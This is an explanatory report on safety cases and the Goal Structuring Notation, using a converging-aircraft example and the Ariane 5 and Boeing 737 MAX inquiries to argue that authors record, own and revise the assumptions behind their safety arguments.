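# Recording the assumptions behind safety arguments so that they can be challenged and revised

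## What is decided when a safety claim is split into smaller claims?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Organisations write them for systems such as aircraft, railways, nuclear plants, offshore platforms and medical devices. The writers start with one broad claim, such as "this aircraft is safe for these tasks", and replace it with smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, an inspection or a set of records to provide evidence for or against it. Splitting a claim in this way is called decomposition, and it always depends on assumptions about the system, its surroundings and the other people and machines that act there.

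### Who writes a safety case and who reads it

Until 1974, British workplace safety law consisted largely of detailed rules for particular industries, which lawmakers added after accidents. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year set goals and left organisations to work out how to meet them. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* traces the wide use of safety cases to that change, although nuclear sites had needed them since 1965. In 1988 an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to safety case regulations for offshore installations. Cullen described the safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", and as part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator.

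The organisation that creates the risk therefore normally writes the safety case. For UK military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205* requires the safety case to have one owner at a time. The official in charge of the programme owns it during development. The duty holder, who answers for risk to life in service, takes it over before in-service flying exposes anyone to that risk, and should review it at least once every 12 months. The Military Aviation Authority expects designers, operators and maintainers to contribute, and considers a team that knows how the aircraft is used better able to write the safety case than one expert with a software tool.

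In civil aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer makes the safety argument for the design, the maintenance organisation for the upkeep and the airline for the operation. According to the Authority's manual, this arrangement works because the context of commercial flying is stable and well understood.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, lists the readers in its *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021): developers, the operators and integrators who receive the system, certification bodies, auditors, regulators and members of the public whom the system may affect. Few of them will read everything. The usual document is a safety case report, which summarises the argument at one point in time and refers to evidence kept elsewhere. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), from the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), asks for such reports at project milestones, including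 before user trials and before the system enters service.

### Why the top claim has to be split

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. People obtain evidence by observing, testing, analysing or simulating a system. A top claim such as "the aircraft is being operated safely" is difficult to support because no observation or test result corresponds to it.

The Military Aviation Authority gives a smaller example. An operator claims that its aircrew are competent for a defined task. No document proves competence directly, so the manual splits the claim into three that evidence can support. These are that the aircrew are qualified, that they are current (they have flown the task recently enough), and that someone assesses them periodically. Course reports and instructors' certificates support the claim about qualification. Logbook checks support the claim about currency, and so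 do aircraft serviceability records, because crews cannot stay in practice without aircraft to fly.

Whoever splits a claim decides, in effect, what it will mean for everyone who relies on it. If the claim that a pilot is competent is split into claims that the pilot is qualified, current and assessed, then "competent" means only those three things, and an exhausted pilot can satisfy them all. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) makes the same point about "safe", which an author may leave undefined in the top claim because the supporting argument defines it.

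### Reading a GSN diagram

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such arguments. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and SCSC now maintains it as a community standard. It has six core elements:

- a goal, drawn as a rectangle, states a claim;
- a strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how a set of subgoals supports a goal;
- a solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence;
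- a context element, drawn as a rounded rectangle, gives or points to information that a reader needs in order to interpret a goal or strategy;
- an assumption, drawn as an oval marked A, is a statement that the author takes as true without supporting it;
- a justification, drawn as an oval marked J, gives the reason for a goal or strategy.

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements of the argument. SupportedBy arrows have a solid head and run down from a goal to the strategy, subgoals or solutions that support it. InContextOf arrows have a hollow head and run sideways from a goal or strategy to the context elements, assumptions or justifications that state its conditions. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

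The strategy only explains how a claim is split, so removing every strategy from a diagram should leave the logic of the claims intact. Every split follows a strategy, even when the author doesn't draw one.

SCSC compares a strategy to the note between two lines of algebra. Its example begins with 3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y, adds the note "Divide both sides by y", and arrives at 3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17. This step is valid only if y is not zero, a condition the note omits. If y is zero, the first line is true for every x, but the second is true only for x = 3.4. In a GSN diagram, such a condition belongs in an assumption attached to the strategy.

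### When the smaller claims are enough

A diagram in which goals G2 and G3 support goal G1 asserts that the truth of G2 and G3 is sufficient to establish G1. Where the strategy carries an assumption, SCSC treats the assumption as true for the purpose of that assertion. Not every condition ends up in an assumption element, so a wider term is useful. A contextual assumption is any statement about the system, its environment or other agents on which a decomposition depends, wherever and however the author records it. The condition that a decomposition has to meet is then:

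*If all the subgoals are true and all the contextual assumptions hold, the parent goal is true.*

Tests and records can settle whether the subgoals are true and still leave open whether they are enough to establish the parent goal. To show that they are not enough, a critic has to describe just one situation in which every subgoal and assumption holds but the parent goal is false. The situation need not have occurred. Engineering arguments can seldom prove that no such situation exists. Drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, and SCSC leaves it to the reader to judge how well the top claim is supported.

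An author can always make the smaller claims sufficient for the original claim by assuming more, so a sufficient decomposition is only as good as its assumptions. In the extreme case, an author could assume that the machine is safe, and the claim that it is safe would follow without any evidence.

### One claim, two splits

In the GSN standard's worked example, the top claim is that an industrial press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant. One part of the argument splits this claim by hazard. The plunger may trap the operator's hands, and the drive machinery may trap the operator's hands or upper body. Each of these three hazards gets a subgoal stating that the design sufficiently mitigates it.

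The same standard also shows a "divide and conquer" split, in which the claim that a system is safe is divided into claims that subsystems A, B and C are safe. For the press, the subsystems might be the cage around the drive belts, the drive and the control unit.

Splitting the claim by hazard can miss a hazard that nobody listed. If a motor fire is not on the list, all three subgoals can be true while the press burns. SCSC shows the assumption that covers this gap: "All credible hazards have been identified". This is a large assumption, and it is hard for reviewers to test. MOD's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* warns that omissions from an argument are harder to identify than faults in what the author has presented.

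A split by subsystem can miss how the parts interact. Suppose the control unit cuts the power as soon as the cage opens, and the drive then takes two seconds to stop. Both meet their specifications, but an operator who opens the cage and reaches in within one second can still lose a hand. MOD procedure therefore calls for projects to reconcile the safety cases of subsystems with that of the whole system, so that someone deals with the interfaces and the assumptions made on either side. MOD guidance on GSN suggests writing the interaction into the argument, for instance by claiming that system A is safe given that system B is in a certain configuration.

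No way of splitting the claim is neutral. The split by hazard would have led someone to ask about the hand and the belt directly, whereas the split by subsystem gives each supplier a claim it can answer for, which matters when several firms build one machine. An author can use more than one split, as in the argument for the press, which addresses the hazards and also claims compliance with each applicable standard.

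### The running example: two aircraft on converging courses

This report uses a small example from here on. The operator of an aircraft, X, has to argue that X will not collide with another aircraft, Y. The operator controls X but not Y.

| Label | Element | Statement | Position in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | X does not collide with Y when their courses converge | Top |
| C1 | Context | The case covers daytime visual flight only | Beside G1 |
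| C2 | Context | The case excludes head-on encounters | Beside G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argument over X's conduct, by which side Y is on | Below G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | Y follows the same rule | Beside S1 |
| A2 | Assumption | Each crew sees the other in time to act | Beside S1 |
| J1 | Justification | The rule binds both aircraft by law | Beside S1 |
| G2 | Goal | X gives way when Y is on its right | Below S1 |
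| G3 | Goal | X holds course and speed when Y is on its left | Below S1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Encounter simulations | Below G2 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Crew check records | Below G3 |

S1 is a natural split because the rule requires opposite conduct of X on the two sides. The operator could instead have split the encounter into stages: X's crew sees Y, decides correctly and manoeuvres in time. Half of A2 would then have become a goal, and the operator would have needed evidence about lookout and visibility from the cockpit. Under S1, the operator assumes that half without evidence. The choice of split therefore also determines which statements need evidence.

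J1 explains why it is reasonable to build an argument on the rule. It is not evidence that Y's crew will obey it. (What a context element commits its author to is a matter of some dispute.)

### The example and the actual rule

The diagram is a teaching example and would not do as a real safety case, but its central rule matches the law. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.3210 Right-of-way* says that when two aircraft converge at approximately the same level, the one with the other on its right gives way, and the other keeps its heading and speed. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Standardised European Rules of the Air (SERA)* (2024) gives the same rule for the European Union. A later revision, EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Standardised European Rules of the Air (SERA)* (2025), lists new guidance on aircraft that take off vertically and the removal of expired text, but no change to right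 of way.

The diagram leaves out a good deal, however:

- Powered aircraft give way to airships, gliders and balloons, and to aircraft that are towing something, whichever side they are on.
- Any aircraft gives way to one that it knows has impaired manoeuvrability.
- Overtaking has its own rule. The overtaking aircraft keeps clear by turning right. C2 excludes head-on encounters and does not exclude overtaking, so a real case would need another context element or another goal.
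- Nothing in the rules relieves a pilot of the duty to take whatever action will best avert a collision. G3, read literally, has X holding its course even when Y plainly is not going to give way.

J1 also needs qualification. The EU rules apply to aircraft flying into, within or out of the Union. They also apply to aircraft registered in a member state when flying elsewhere, but only to the extent that they do not conflict with local rules. Even where the rules apply, a pilot may depart from them under EASA's text when this is absolutely necessary for safety.

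### How G1 can fail while G2 and G3 hold

Suppose that X is flying north and Y is flying east at the same level. Each is doing 100 knots and is one nautical mile from the point where their paths cross. Y is on X's left, so Y should give way. X's crew holds course and speed, as G3 states. Y's crew sees X in good time but, contrary to A1, also holds course. The two aircraft reach the crossing point together 36 seconds later. G2 is true, because X would have given way if Y had been on its right. G3 and A2 are also true, but G1 is false.

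It is no safer if Y comes from X's right, flying west, with the speeds and distances unchanged. X turns right to pass behind Y, as G2 requires. Y's crew wrongly believes that Y must give way, and turns left to pass behind X. If both aircraft turn 90 degrees at the same time, they avoid the first collision point but head for another, at the opposite corner of the square that their tracks form.

A1 can also fail when Y's crew obeys the law. If X has an engine and Y is a glider approaching from the left, the exception for gliders applies and Y may hold its course. A crew on X that has learned only G2 and G3 will hold course too.

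Better evidence of the kind the operator already has would not help in any of these cases. Sn2 consists of records about X's own crew. The Y in Sn1 is simulated and behaves as its programmer decided, so A1 would still be an assumption even if the operator ran ten times as many simulations.

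## Why write down the assumptions behind a decomposition?

The main reason for recording A1, the assumption that Y follows the same rule, is accountability, meaning that the operator of X has to answer for its choices to someone who can reject them. If the operator had left A1 out of its diagram, a reviewer would have seen a sensible strategy, two subgoals and evidence for both, and might have asked only for more simulations.

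### The argument from accountability

The argument has four premises:

1. A decomposition is a choice, since the operator of X could have split its claim differently.
2. Whether the smaller claims are enough depends on facts about the world that those claims do not state, such as whether Y's crew follows the rule.
3. Reviewers can judge only what they can identify.
4. When a choice exposes people to risk, someone other than the person who made it should be able to judge it.

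It follows that authors should record the assumptions on which their decompositions depend. An author who leaves one out puts the choice beyond review.

The fourth premise is a value judgement, but goal-setting safety law already depends on it. Under such law, the organisation that creates the risk decides what "safe" requires, usually in private. The safety case lets others examine that decision.

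The third premise is too strong. Even if A1 appeared nowhere, a reviewer who knows about gliders could think of the case in which Y rightly holds its course. But that reviewer would have to reconstruct the assumption first, and would not know whether the operator had considered it. A weaker premise is enough, namely that without a record, review depends on a reviewer happening to think of the right question.

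Even if all four premises are true, they show only that recording assumptions makes review possible. Reviewers may still not read the assumptions, or may read them and agree with a mistaken one. Official inquiries into two aerospace failures provide a test of how much the record matters.

### Ariane 5: a number that stayed small on another rocket

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official Inquiry Board's report, attributes the failure to software carried over from Ariane 4.

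The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Before launch, an alignment function works out which way is down and which is north. It serves no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could restart without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the rocket would have the same software as its predecessor.

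The alignment function computes a value called horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, where any value above 32,767 causes an error. Programmers can add code to protect a conversion against this error, but that code uses computing time, and the project had set a maximum workload target of 80% for the computer.

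The engineers therefore looked for the conversions that could go wrong. They found seven variables at risk, protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

This is a decomposition, although nobody drew it in GSN. The parent goal would be that no conversion error stops the computer, with one subgoal for each of the seven variables. Protective code supports four of the subgoals, and the other three depend on assumptions about how large their variables can become in flight.

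The assumption about horizontal bias was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The backup unit stopped 36.7 seconds after the ignition command for the main engine, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The alignment function would have switched itself off about ten seconds after the units stopped.

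The rocket could have survived the conversion error, but the specification required the computer to shut down after any such error. The designers had assumed that faults would be random hardware failures, which a backup could handle. Both units ran the same software and sensed the same motion, so the backup could not protect against this error.

Partners at several contractual levels had made the decision jointly. But the Board found no direct reference in the source code to the justification for it, and the project had a great deal of other documentation, so the Board concluded that the assumption, "although agreed, was essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". It also found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

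The supplier did not test the unit against the trajectory because the specification did not include it. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. The later system simulations used a software model instead of the real units, partly because the project considered the units fully qualified.

A written limit would probably have changed the outcome. The Board thought that suppliers should have to declare the operating restrictions of every mission-critical device, and that such a declaration would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. This counterfactual is plausible, because an engineer could have checked the planned trajectory against a stated limit on horizontal velocity without reading any code.

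The reviews that did take place involved external experts and dealt with thousands of potential problems, but they missed this one. Lions and the Board recommended that the project identify all the flight software's implicit assumptions about the values it receives, and check them against the restrictions on the equipment. They also wanted reviews to include outsiders and to consider the substance of the arguments instead of checking that the verifications had been done.

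### The 737 MAX: how quickly pilots would react

The Ariane assumption concerned a quantity that engineers could calculate. In the Boeing 737 MAX, the assumptions concerned what pilots would do.

Two of these aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused a flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down. MCAS was meant to improve the aircraft's handling when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. It took that angle from a single sensor and responded to a high reading by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

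Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that analysis after the accidents. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing used:

- pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure;
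- countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength;
- the pilot acts immediately to reduce the increased control forces, for instance by re-trimming;
- trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the regulations and guidance of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On this basis, Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class determines how strict the design requirements are.

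Boeing also put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop, but the test did not include the sensor failure that might cause all this. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On an earlier flight of the Indonesian aircraft, another crew had the same fault and landed safely. The NTSB found that the crews of the three flights responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

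Specialists from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions examined what "immediately" meant in practice. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the design assumed pilots would take one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so under this assumption the stabiliser would move a little over one degree before the pilot intervened.

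The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming and what to do about it. The reviewers found no studies that supported the figures, but they found FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. In a NASA study they found, airline pilots were also substantially slower than the guidance assumed.

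Meanwhile, Boeing made MCAS more powerful, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

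Raising the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the pilot's reaction time more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser reaches 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds, before the pilot was expected to have reacted, but takes more than nine seconds to reach 2.5 degrees. With the higher limit, a pilot who reacts after four seconds faces a movement of about 1.1 degrees, and one who reacts after nine seconds faces more than twice as much. The flight recorders registered first movements lasting ten seconds on the Indonesian accident flight and nine on the Ethiopian one.

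Even with the lower limit, however, a slow reaction could be dangerous. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the condition "catastrophic".

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Those that deal most directly with assumptions ask the FAA to:

- require Boeing, for the 737 MAX, to consider how all possible alerts affect pilots wherever it had assumed an immediate and appropriate response, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary;
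- require the same of the manufacturers of all other transport aircraft certified in the United States;
- develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots' recognition and response;
- write those methods into its regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that the guidance already permits.

Under the remaining recommendations, the FAA would inform foreign regulators, set standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which action to take first, and then require those tools.

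### Missing, misplaced and out of date

In these two cases, assumptions escaped proper review in three different ways.

Some assumptions are never written down. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator tests dealt with the pilot's response to MCAS regardless of the underlying cause. This works only if the cause doesn't affect how the pilot responds. That assumption is not among the four listed, and the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not mention the accompanying alerts. To find the assumption, a reviewer would have had to notice that a test did not include a stick shaker.

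Other assumptions are written down, but where the reviewer will not look. The reasoning about Ariane's variables was lost in the volume of documentation. Boeing kept the details of its hazard analysis in internal "coordination sheets" and gave the FAA a summary. From July 2015 these sheets recorded the typical four-second reaction and the catastrophic result of a slow one. Boeing repeated this information in updates until 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Boeing never gave it to the FAA, because it was not specifically required to.

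Nobody on the Ariane project seems to have gained from the obscurity, but Boeing had a motive for it. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". The committee could not determine whether Boeing's later omissions were deliberate. Boeing replied that it had told regulators many times that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff had observed it in flight tests.

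Both accounts may be accurate, since telling some FAA staff about a change is different from putting it in the documents that reviewers use. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that disconnected FAA groups received fragmented information about MCAS. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

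A well-known assumption can also go out of date. Ariane is the clearer example, because the project moved the software to a faster rocket without checking the old margin against the new trajectory. In Boeing's case, pilots did re-evaluate the MCAS hazards in a motion simulator after the change of March 2016, and Boeing kept the same classification. But none of its simulator tests examined the combined effect of the alerts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that the design assumptions had not been adequately reviewed, updated or validated, and found that the certification plans did not mention the extension to low speed.

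On the day that Boeing's managers approved the redesign, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it. Removing the references meant that airline pilots would know less about MCAS just as it became more important for them to recognise its failure.

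A longer list of assumptions would have helped only with the one that was missing. The FAA needed to receive the coordination sheets, and the change of rocket needed to automatically trigger a check of the Ariane margin.

The 737 case also suggests that recording an assumption may not be enough to get it revised. FAA guidance stated the assumption that the pilot would act immediately to reduce control forces, and every manufacturer and regulator could read it. The assumption stayed in use even though a joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that the available methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory.

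Reviewers also had limited time. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while the Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Recording an assumption helps reviewers question it, but they still need the time and expertise.

### If assumptions are unlimited, which ones should be recorded?

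Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied how software changes over years of use, argued around 1990 that any program used in the real world contains an unlimited number of assumptions. A finite program can't describe an infinite world in full, so programmers leave almost everything out. Leaving something out amounts to assuming that it doesn't matter. A change in the world can later make one of these assumptions false, even if nobody changes the program.

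The same applies to a safety argument. The operator of X assumes that Y's crew is conscious, that neither aircraft is on fire, that the sun will not dazzle both crews at once, and so on indefinitely. Lehman's point means that a complete list is impossible. A very long list is also a poor choice, because an important assumption could be hard to find in it, as the Ariane assumption was among so many other documents. An author therefore needs a rule for choosing which assumptions to record.

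James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed Assumption-Based Planning for military planning, and Dewar described it in a 2002 book of the same name. The planner takes an existing plan and checks whether each assumption is *load-bearing* and whether it is *vulnerable*. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change to the plan, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail during the life of the plan. Assumptions that are both deserve the most attention.

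The collision example has statements of each kind:

| Statement | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Y follows the same rule (A1) | Yes | Yes, Y may be a glider or its crew may make a mistake |
| Each crew sees the other in time to act (A2) | Yes | Yes, in haze or when a crew is busy |
| X turns right when its pilot steers right | Yes | Hardly, in a maintained aircraft |
| The two crews speak the same language | No, the argument does not use the radio | Yes |

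The next step in Dewar's method is to identify *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that indicate an assumption is becoming more vulnerable. Signposts are useful only if somebody monitors them. For A1, a signpost might be a gliding club opening nearby, or a third report in one year of an aircraft failing to give way.

The planner also considers *shaping actions*, which make the assumption less likely to fail, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. For example, the operator of X could brief the gliding club on its routes as a shaping action and fit a collision-warning device as a hedge. A hedge brings its own assumptions, such as that both crews will follow their warning devices. Before the mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002, one crew followed its device while the other followed the air traffic controller.

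Dewar's two tests need one adjustment for safety cases. It is safer to record every load-bearing assumption the author can identify, and to use vulnerability to decide how much evidence and monitoring each one needs. An Ariane 4 engineer would have called the limit on horizontal bias load-bearing but not vulnerable, and would have been right about that rocket. But if authors leave out such assumptions, the next team to reuse the system will not know about them. The entry for horizontal bias could have been a single line giving the limit, with any change of trajectory as its signpost.

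This rule can't help with assumptions that the author has not thought of, which outsiders have to find.

### When a listed assumption becomes a disclaimer

A list of assumptions can also protect its author from blame. After a collision, the operator of X could point to A1 and say that its argument was sound, that it had clearly stated the argument's dependence on Y, and that Y's crew broke the rule. Even if all of this is true, the operator still sent its aircraft out on an assumption it had never checked.

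An assumption in a safety case states a condition on the claim. If the condition fails, the operator can no longer rely on the claim and has to change the operation or the argument. A disclaimer in a contract settles who bears the loss if something goes wrong. If nobody would change anything on learning that an assumption was false, the assumption is only a disclaimer. The Nimrod Review of 2009, into the loss of a British military aircraft, criticised a safety case that had become a paperwork exercise.

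One remedy is to name an owner for each important assumption. The Military Aviation Authority already requires each safety case to have a single owner, and the two inquiries suggest why individual assumptions might need one too. For Ariane, partners at several contractual levels shared the decision about the variables, and the Board asked for "clear cut authority and responsibility" in future.

With the 737 MAX, several parties could blame one another. Boeing relied on FAA guidance that allowed manufacturers to assume pilots would respond appropriately, partly on condition that they designed their systems to minimise crew errors. The airlines trained pilots using manuals that did not describe MCAS. None of the inquiries identifies one person whose job was to find out whether an ordinary crew would react in four seconds.

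The owner does not have to be the person whose behaviour the assumption describes. Y's crew can make A1 true, but has never heard of X's safety case and has not agreed to support it. The operator relies on A1, so the owner should be someone who works for the operator. The entry in the record might read:

- **Assumption:** Y follows the same right-of-way rule as X.
- **Owner:** the operator's head of flight safety.
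- **Signposts:** a third report in a year of an aircraft failing to give way; a new gliding site near the route.
- **If it fails:** suspend flights on the route until the operator has revised the argument.

The last line gives the owner an action to take, instead of only making them the person to blame. It works only if the head of flight safety has the power to suspend flights and won't be punished for using it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA, and internal procedures that made it harder for them to speak to the regulator directly. An owner in that position might know an assumption was false and be unable to do much about it.

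Giving each assumption an owner could also lead authors to record fewer of them, because each one creates work for somebody. An organisation can counter this by making authors answerable for leaving out any assumption that they could reasonably have identified and whose failure would undermine the argument. Neither accident shows whether a named owner would have acted in time.

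## How does the Goal Structuring Notation record context, and what does a context element assert?

A recorded assumption is more useful if readers can see which claims depend on it. A log entry can give the owner and signposts of A1, but it doesn't show whether A1 matters to the crew checks, to the simulations or to the whole case. The position of A1 in a GSN diagram does show this. The rules for what an element's position means are short, and they are fairly clear for assumptions and justifications. For context elements, they have led to a dispute over whether an author who attaches something to a claim, such as a hazard list, also vouches for it.

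### What each element states

In version 3 of the GSN standard, SCSC defines the three elements that stand beside goals and strategies as follows:

| Element | What it presents | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A reference to information, or a statement | Noun phrase for a reference, full sentence for a statement | C1: The case covers daytime visual flight only |
| Assumption | "An intentionally unsubstantiated statement" | Full sentence | A1: Y follows the same rule |
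| Justification | "A statement of rationale" | Full sentence | J1: The rule binds both aircraft by law |

Unlike a full sentence, a noun phrase such as "hazard list" can't be true or false, so readers can't see from it what the author is committed to and have to work out what the author means by including it.

The core rules let authors attach these elements to goals and strategies, but not to solutions. If the simulations in Sn1 cover only one type of aircraft, the operator has to write that limit beside G2, the goal that Sn1 supports.

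SCSC gives two examples of misused context, both attached to a claim that a system fails less than once in a million years. The first is the system's fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into a large one. The fault tree is evidence, so it belongs in a solution. The second is a statement that the system has no common mode failures, meaning that no single cause disables several parts at once. The claim depends on that statement, so it belongs in an assumption.

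### Beside a goal or beside a strategy

An assumption attached to a goal makes the claim itself conditional, while one attached to a strategy makes only the division of the goal into subgoals conditional.

In the collision example, A1 is beside S1. The operator therefore claims without qualification that X does not collide with Y, but its argument works only if Y follows the rule. If the operator moved A1 beside G1, the claim would become "if Y follows the same rule, X does not collide with Y". The operator would then claim nothing about what happens if Y's crew breaks the rule.

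This matters when A1 fails. If A1 is beside S1, the operator still claims that X is safe from Y and has to find another argument, perhaps one based on a collision-warning device. If A1 is beside G1, the encounter falls outside the claim, so the operator doesn't have to argue that X is safe from Y. The passengers on X would probably prefer the unconditional claim. But a manager who reads only G1 and the elements beside it will not see A1 if it is one level down, beside S1.

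The role of context also depends on what it is attached to. Context attached to a goal defines or limits the scope of the claim. Context attached to a strategy helps explain how the strategy splits the goal, or defines the terms it uses. A justification attached to a goal gives the reason for including the goal or wording it a certain way, without changing the goal's meaning. A justification attached to a strategy gives the reason for accepting that line of argument.

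### What the lower goals inherit

Context and assumptions apply to the whole argument below the element they are attached to. C1 and C2 are attached to G1, so they also apply to S1, G2, G3 and the two solutions, and the author doesn't have to repeat them. A justification applies only to its own goal or strategy, so an author who needs it elsewhere has to restate it or draw another arrow.

This difference exists because context and assumptions affect what has to be shown. If C1 limited G1 to daytime but did not limit G2, the operator would have to prove that X gives way at night to support a claim about daytime. A justification only explains one choice. J1 is a reason for building the argument on the right-of-way rule, not for trusting the encounter simulations under G2.

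An element's position also determines which branches inherit it. In the GSN standard's press example, one strategy deals with hazards and another with compliance. The compliance goals would inherit the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified" if it were attached to the top goal, but not if it were attached to the hazard strategy.

Nothing below an element may contradict its context. GSN allows one goal to support two parents, but this needs care because the shared goal inherits context from both. If the operator of X reused G2 in a case for night flying, G2 would inherit "daytime only" from one parent and "night only" from the other.

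Inheritance also affects the evidence. Because A1 applies to everything below S1, the programmer of the simulations may give every Y a crew that obeys the rule, and an instructor may test X's crew only against aircraft that give way when they should. Crews could then pass every check without having practised for a Y that holds its course, and neither the programmer nor the instructor would have broken the rules of GSN. Someone who reads only the simulation report might not realise that A1 limits it, so an important assumption is worth repeating there even though the notation doesn't require it.

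### Steps 2 and 4 of the six-step method

Tim Kelly, who developed much of GSN in a 1998 doctoral thesis at the University of York, set out a method for building an argument from the top down. SCSC reproduces its six steps:

1. Identify the goals.
2. Define the basis on which the goals are stated.
3. Identify a strategy to support each goal.
4. Define the basis on which the strategy is stated.
5. Elaborate the strategy into new goals, and return to step 1 for each of them.
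6. Where evidence can support a goal directly, identify the solution.

Authors write down the conditions in steps 2 and 4.

In step 2, the author looks for terms in the goal that a reader might misunderstand. These can concern the system, its surroundings or the argument itself. Everyday terms that the author and reader share need no definition. For example, G1 is "X does not collide with Y when their courses converge". "Collide" is clear enough, but the operator can add a reference to the aircraft's type and equipment to define "X".

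"Y" is harder, because the diagram gives no indication of what Y may be. The operator could add either of these as C3:

- Y is any aircraft that X may meet on the route.
- Y is a powered aeroplane that is not towing anything.

The wider definition includes gliders, so G2 and G3 are no longer enough to establish G1. The narrower definition removes most of the exceptions to the rule and makes the split work better, but X can still hit a glider. An operator that chooses the narrower definition needs to deal with gliders elsewhere. SCSC warns against arguments that cover too little, and gives the example "The system is safe on Tuesdays".

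In step 4, the author examines the strategy in the same way and records what the split depends on in the system, its operating context, its users or its environment. If readers might question the approach, the author also gives reasons for it. For S1, this produces A1, A2 and J1. But the operator should also ask whether "right" and "left" cover every encounter, because an overtaking Y is directly behind X and a climbing Y may be directly below. Step 4 should therefore add either an assumption that Y is always to the left or right of X, or a further limit on the scope.

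J1 needs more than a sentence, because the EU rules apply to aircraft outside the Union only where local rules don't conflict with them. For such cases, SCSC allows an *away goal* in place of a justification. An away goal repeats a claim that the author argues in another part of the safety case. Here the claim might be that the right-of-way rule applies to every aircraft on X's route, and the other part would contain the legal argument.

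### When an assumption should become a goal

Because an assumption needs no supporting argument, an author can use the symbol for something that a week of testing would settle.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds little logical difference between an assumption and any other subclaim, because the parent claim needs all of them to be true. In practice, the argument's author has to provide evidence for a goal but not for an assumption. An assumption should therefore become a goal if the argument depends on it and the author could reasonably obtain evidence about it.

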